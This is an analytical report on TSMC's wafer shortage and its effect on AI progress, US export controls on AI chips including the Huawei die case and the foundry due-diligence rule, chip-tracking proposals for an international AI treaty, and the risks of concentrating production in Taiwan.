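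TSMC's spending record supports the argument. Its capital expenditure averaged $33 billion in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for Nvidia's GPUs took off. It spent about half of its revenue on factories and equipment in 2021 and 2022 but only about a third in 2024 and 2025, and it plans to spend about 35% in 2026. Huang said in April that if TSMC did its job right, revenue would continue to grow faster than capital expenditure. TSMC held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so lack of money was not limiting its spending, at least by 2026.

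TSMC's pricing makes the shortage worse. In June, CEO C.C. Wei promised shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before …'*). Stable prices help customers who get wafers, but TSMC earns less from each additional wafer than it would at higher prices, so it has less reason to risk building too much capacity. Customers could take on some of that risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing purchases years ahead, which would give TSMC more reason to build.

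A long shortage also has drawbacks for TSMC, however. In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the shortage was pushing demand to other foundries. Wei has given different accounts of how much this matters. In April he said that TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not its competitors, but in July he said he considered the competition every time he thought about business.

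### TSMC's reply and the case for caution

Wei told reporters in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He called that year's growth "insane" and said TSMC was speeding up its expansion. He has also insisted that TSMC does not favour any customer while capacity is short.

In *'Remember his face'*, Shilov (2026) reported in December that Wei had more recently blamed the lack of wafers on a shortage of chipmaking tools, in front of customers and the heads of TSMC's suppliers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. In July, though, Huang had said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Toolmakers also have to decide years ahead how much to build, and they rely on orders from companies such as TSMC. If TSMC ordered too little in 2023 and 2024, it probably contributed to the tool shortage as well.

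TSMC's recent history is the better defence of its caution. In 2021 it announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $96 billion. But the pandemic boom in phones and PCs ended, and TSMC's revenue fell by almost 9% in 2023. Cutting capital expenditure that year looks like a mistake now, but TSMC made the decision while some of its N7 capacity stood idle.

Demand for AI could fall in the same way. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether it was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether it would dip before then. In October, 박 reported that Asian chip shares had fallen sharply as investors worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres and about calls to slow AI development.

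TSMC could afford one year of overbuilding. Writing off $62 billion of investment evenly over five years would cost about $12 billion a year, or 7% of its expected 2026 revenue, and its operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter. Several such years followed by a long fall in demand would be far more serious, and could leave it with less money to develop later nodes. That possibility justifies some caution, but it is a weak reason for keeping investment at about a third of revenue while customers were already short of chips.

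### Memory, power and data centres

More wafers would have produced more computing power only if the other inputs, such as electricity, had also been available. Cloud companies told Wei in January that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that silicon from TSMC was now the bottleneck. Wei said he had also looked into turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no serious problem.

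Cloud companies have a reason to tell a supplier that its product is the only thing holding them up, but not all of them had been saying so. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that power was his biggest problem and that he could end up with chips he was unable to plug in. The main constraint probably varies between companies and even between sites.

By October TSMC also had findings from its own teams, and it told analysts that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power, construction and customers' finances. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. According to 郑, Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow over the longer term, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

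Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, said in December that it needed more wafers from TSMC, but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also lists optical components, circuit boards and advanced packaging as limits on its output. A shortage of any of these can delay finished products even when the silicon is ready.

Memory was at least as serious a problem. *AI: TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that Nvidia had asked TSMC to consider making 3D DRAM, a type of advanced memory, because of an intense shortage. Asking its main chipmaker to enter a new business suggests that Nvidia was worried about more than wafers. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. The margins do not show which product was scarcer, because memory prices had soared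 while TSMC held back its own prices.

Wafers were therefore still a bottleneck in late 2026, but no longer the only one. If TSMC had produced 30% more wafers that autumn, the number of working accelerators would probably have risen by much less than 30%.

### Chip supply and AI progress

The pace of AI also depends on how much developers can do with each chip, which increases partly through better chip design. Wei said in January that performance had roughly doubled or tripled with each generation from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin, so computing power can grow much faster than the number of wafers.

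Better algorithms may matter even more. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

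A training run of 10^26 operations requires a small share of TSMC's output. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, about 13,000 GPUs can complete 10^26 operations in three months. At 30 GPUs to a wafer, making them would take about 430 wafers, or perhaps twice as many to allow for defects. TSMC's N3 lines alone can produce about 175,000 wafers a month.

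But developers also need chips to test ideas, generate training data and serve their users, as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures cover only Anthropic, and other companies may train their models with more compute.

A rough calculation suggests that a shortage might delay AI progress by a few months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need a sixth as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. In July an analyst at Deutsche Bank suggested that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above TSMC's supply. Efficiency gains at the estimated rate would make up for a gap of that size in about two to three months (ln 1.3/ln 6 to ln 1.5/ln 6 years). Wei said only that the gap was "very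 big", but even if demand were twice supply, the delay would be less than five months.

These figures assume that algorithms improve just as quickly when researchers have fewer chips, which is doubtful because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. If the shortage slowed improvement from sixfold to fivefold a year, developers would lose a little over a month of progress for every year the shortage lasted, on top of the initial delay.

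The shortage probably has a more direct effect on how many people can use AI. With fewer chips, a company can answer fewer requests or run fewer agents, however good its models are. In January Bruce Lu, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, told Wei that the use of tokens, the small units of text that models process, was growing by 15% a quarter. That is about 75% a year, well above the growth TSMC forecast for its accelerator revenue. Faster chips might make up the difference. When Lu asked how many tokens TSMC's plans could support, though, Wei said he had lost track.

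## TSMC as a point of control over AI chips

Nearly every AI accelerator passes through TSMC, so a government that can decide whom TSMC serves can restrict a whole country's supply. The United States has used this power against Chinese companies since 2020, and some researchers want an international limit on AI development that relies on the same concentration of chip production. The US controls have failed on a large scale at least once, at TSMC.

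### TSMC-made dies in Huawei's accelerators

In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. Every advanced factory uses such tools, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. It matched one TSMC had produced for another customer, reportedly the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

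Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips of this design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. His estimate covers chips made, so the number that reached Huawei could be lower. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China release about a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, also puts the number of dies in the millions and dates the exports to 2023 and 2024.

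The order was small for TSMC but very large for Huawei. If each wafer yielded 60 to 80 good dies, three million dies would have taken 38,000 to 50,000 wafers, at most 0.2% of what TSMC shipped in those two years. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so three million could supply up to 1.5 million accelerators. By comparison, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in several 910C samples a year after its first discovery.

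TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and that it reported the matching die to the US Department of Commerce itself. In October 2024 it said it had no sign that it was under investigation. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that the penalty could be $1 billion or more (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). A $1 billion penalty would be less than 1% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the case would end. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement by early December 2026.

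In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to halt some shipments of AI chips to China. It did this by letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024) also cites a Chinese report that TSMC had told Chinese designers of AI chips and GPUs it would suspend their orders for chips at 7 nanometres and below.

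TSMC receives the design files for every chip it makes and counts every wafer, but it can't tell from either who will use the finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, notes in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a customer's contract can forbid a foundry to analyse its design files. Even a foundry that is allowed to analyse them can find it hard to work out how fast the chip will be.

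### The foundry due-diligence rule

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 relies on a chip's process node and transistor count, which are easier to check than its performance. The foundry always knows the node, and it can establish the transistor count together with the packaging company.

The rule covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Officials presume that any such chip is a controlled AI chip, which needs a licence, unless the foundry can show otherwise. There were originally three ways to do so:

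- The designer is on a government list of approved companies, which began with 33 names including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon. Designers based in Taiwan or certain other countries could also qualify as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information to pass on to the US government.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
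- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing. The first list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Intel and TSMC.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, counted across all the dies in a package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor, with 19 billion transistors, is well under the limit, while Nvidia's A100, with 54 billion, and Blackwell, with 208 billion, exceed it. Under earlier guidance, foundries were to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

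For a while it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied, because it depended partly on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau continued to administer the foundry rule, and in April 2026 it gave designers more time, until 31 December, to apply for approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But in August Moolenaar was still asking the bureau to confirm that the rule was in force. He warned that foundries might otherwise believe they could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks.

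In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining options for overcoming the presumption depend on where the chip designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

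The change affected TSMC's customers immediately. Before 19 November, TSMC could check some Chinese designs itself and make those it found to be below the limits, but it can no longer do this for the affected customers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter, says TSMC ordered a halt to these customers' work at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain US licences. They can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules.

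Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day, two years after the Huawei discovery. Under the new rule, the government judges these designs instead of TSMC. It should be harder to mislead than TSMC, but the rule will also stop some harmless orders.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

The foundry rule already creates a partial register of AI chips. Every quarter, foundries must report the names and quantities of the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. They do not have to file these reports for approved designers, so the register leaves out the chips of Nvidia, AMD and the other companies that design most accelerators.

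*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty's authorities would find existing chips, track new ones from the supply chain and check how their owners use them.

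*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. It describes a system that would follow each accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Officials would normally refuse transfers outside the system and halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because there are so few factories to watch.

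Inspectors at TSMC could compare the number of parts at each stage. The table shows what they might find for 1,000 wafers of Blackwell-sized dies, assuming 70% of dies pass their tests and 98% of packages work.

| What inspectors count | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 60,000 |
| Dies that pass testing | 42,000 |
| HBM stacks delivered for them | 168,000 |
| Working packages | 20,580 |

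If TSMC reported only 15,000 working packages, the inspectors would ask what had happened to some 11,000 good dies. They could check the answer against the memory makers' delivery records and the scrapped parts. Over a year, these counts would give a reliable upper limit on the new computing power any customer could have received from TSMC.

In the Huawei case, where the number of dies was never the problem, inspectors would also have had to follow the dies after they left TSMC, to the packaging company and then to the data centre. Chips can change hands even after that. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips, over possible export violations. They also said that US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth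 of semiconductors.

A register that starts now would miss the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

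Much smaller groups of chips would matter under the draft treaty. About 130 Blackwell GPUs, running at the speed assumed earlier, could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in three months. Five wafers could supply that many GPUs, or perhaps ten after allowing for defects. The limit of 16 H100s is much stricter, since that many would need about five years for the same run.

A count of chips also doesn't measure how they are used. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without importing any. The November rule therefore requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers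 it processes. Enforcing the rule depends on what data-centre operators know and report about their customers, and an inspector at TSMC could not see that information.

### How long the concentration will last

The main objection to these schemes is that they depend on a concentration of production at TSMC that may not last. If China can make enough accelerators at home, or other foundries take a large share of the market, monitoring TSMC will be much less useful. The controls themselves encourage Chinese production, because a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC has a strong reason to order from SMIC instead, as Huawei does.

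The evidence so far suggests that Chinese production is still a poor substitute for TSMC's. Huawei was using TSMC dies in its leading accelerator in 2025, and other Chinese designers kept using TSMC's 7-nanometre process for as long as the rules allowed. SMIC still has no EUV machines. But the register could become inadequate even if the controls fail only partly, because a few thousand domestic accelerators outside it would be enough for many training runs that the draft treaty would ban.

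Rival foundries elsewhere are also attracting money. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported in December that Intel would spend noticeably more on new capacity, and that some customers were considering investments or prepayments to secure a share of that capacity. Growth at these foundries threatens monitoring less than growth at SMIC, because Intel and Samsung are in countries that already cooperate on export controls, and inspectors could count wafers at three companies almost as well as at one. It would still make an agreement harder to negotiate, since more companies and governments would have to accept inspections.

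Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain may become less concentrated, and treat this as a reason to act soon. Their treaty would also cover Chinese production, with China as one of its leaders and SMIC's factories subject to the same tracking, but this works only if China signs. US export controls have to work without China's consent, and they become less effective with every accelerator that China can make for itself.

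Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret factories are not yet a serious problem, because nobody could hide one large and complex enough to make frontier AI chips. They accept that this will change if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power, but they think the search for hidden data centres would fail first, since data centres are smaller and easier to hide than factories. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, which makes this a near-term concern. At that rate, in two years a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 today. The draft treaty tries to slow these gains by also restricting research, but compliance with those restrictions would be far harder to verify than the number of wafers leaving a factory.

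### The risk to production in Taiwan

Reliance on TSMC makes the supply of AI chips easy to monitor but also easy to interrupt. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could stop TSMC's factories without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Natural gas generates about half of its electricity, and the island stores enough gas for roughly 11 days.

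Estimates of the cost of a disruption in Taiwan depend on what would stop and for how long. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that losing all Taiwanese foundries for one year would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) estimated that a blockade halting Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response.

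Both estimates predate the AI boom and cover chips of all kinds, so they are of little direct use for judging the effect on AI. Data centres would keep running on the accelerators they already had but would receive very few new ones. TSMC's customers could not quickly get their chips made elsewhere, because moving a design to another foundry takes years.

Earthquakes are much more frequent but have so far done little damage. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion ($90 million). A weaker earthquake closer to its Tainan factories cost it about NT$5.3 billion in January 2025. A stronger one near Tainan or Hsinchu could do far more damage, since TSMC makes most of its leading-edge wafers in a few clusters of neighbouring factories.

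### Arizona and Taiwan's own rules

TSMC's largest project outside Taiwan is in Arizona. TSMC announced a $12 billion factory there in 2020 and had raised its planned investment to $165 billion by March 2025. In July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026), it added another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. The commitment spans many years, and TSMC may not build everything on schedule.

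TSMC's first Arizona factory makes N4 chips, including Blackwell dies, and the second will add N3 in 2027. TSMC's packaging plants there will open later. Until then, most accelerator dies made in Arizona must be sent to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so the American factory provides little protection against a blockade of Taiwan. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Intel's packaging could also help if customers had prepared their designs for it.

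Most leading-edge capacity will stay in Taiwan for years. Under the $165 billion plan, TSMC expected Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer nodes once all the factories were complete. The further $100 billion may raise that share. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in January 2026 that he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, but Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

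The United States can already restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan because the factories there use American technology, but it relies on TSMC's records and the Taiwanese government's cooperation to enforce those limits. In Arizona, US officials can inspect the site and obtain records through American courts. The president could also use the Defense Production Act to put US government orders first, so Washington could direct production there as well as forbid it. But TSMC would still own the factories, and they would still depend on its engineers in Taiwan to develop each new process.

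Taiwan has its own reasons to limit TSMC's move overseas. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries are more likely to defend the island while they depend on its chips. Focus Taiwan reported that when TSMC announced the extra investment in July, the government repeated that the largest capacity and most advanced technology must remain in Taiwan. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act allows the government to refuse investments abroad that threaten national security. Officials have since said that TSMC's overseas factories must stay at least two generations behind its best technology at home.

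Taiwan also controls exports and technology directly. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Under its National Security Act, anyone who passes key technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, to hostile foreign powers faces up to 12 years in prison. In September 2026 the government was investigating 166 cases in a campaign against hidden Chinese ownership of technology companies (Hale, 2026, *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*).

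These policies conflict with the aim of making the supply of AI chips safer. Arizona will start making N3 wafers almost five years after Taiwan did. If a blockade began in late 2027, TSMC could make dies for Blackwell and perhaps Rubin in Arizona, but it could not make the N2 dies for AMD's newest accelerators there.
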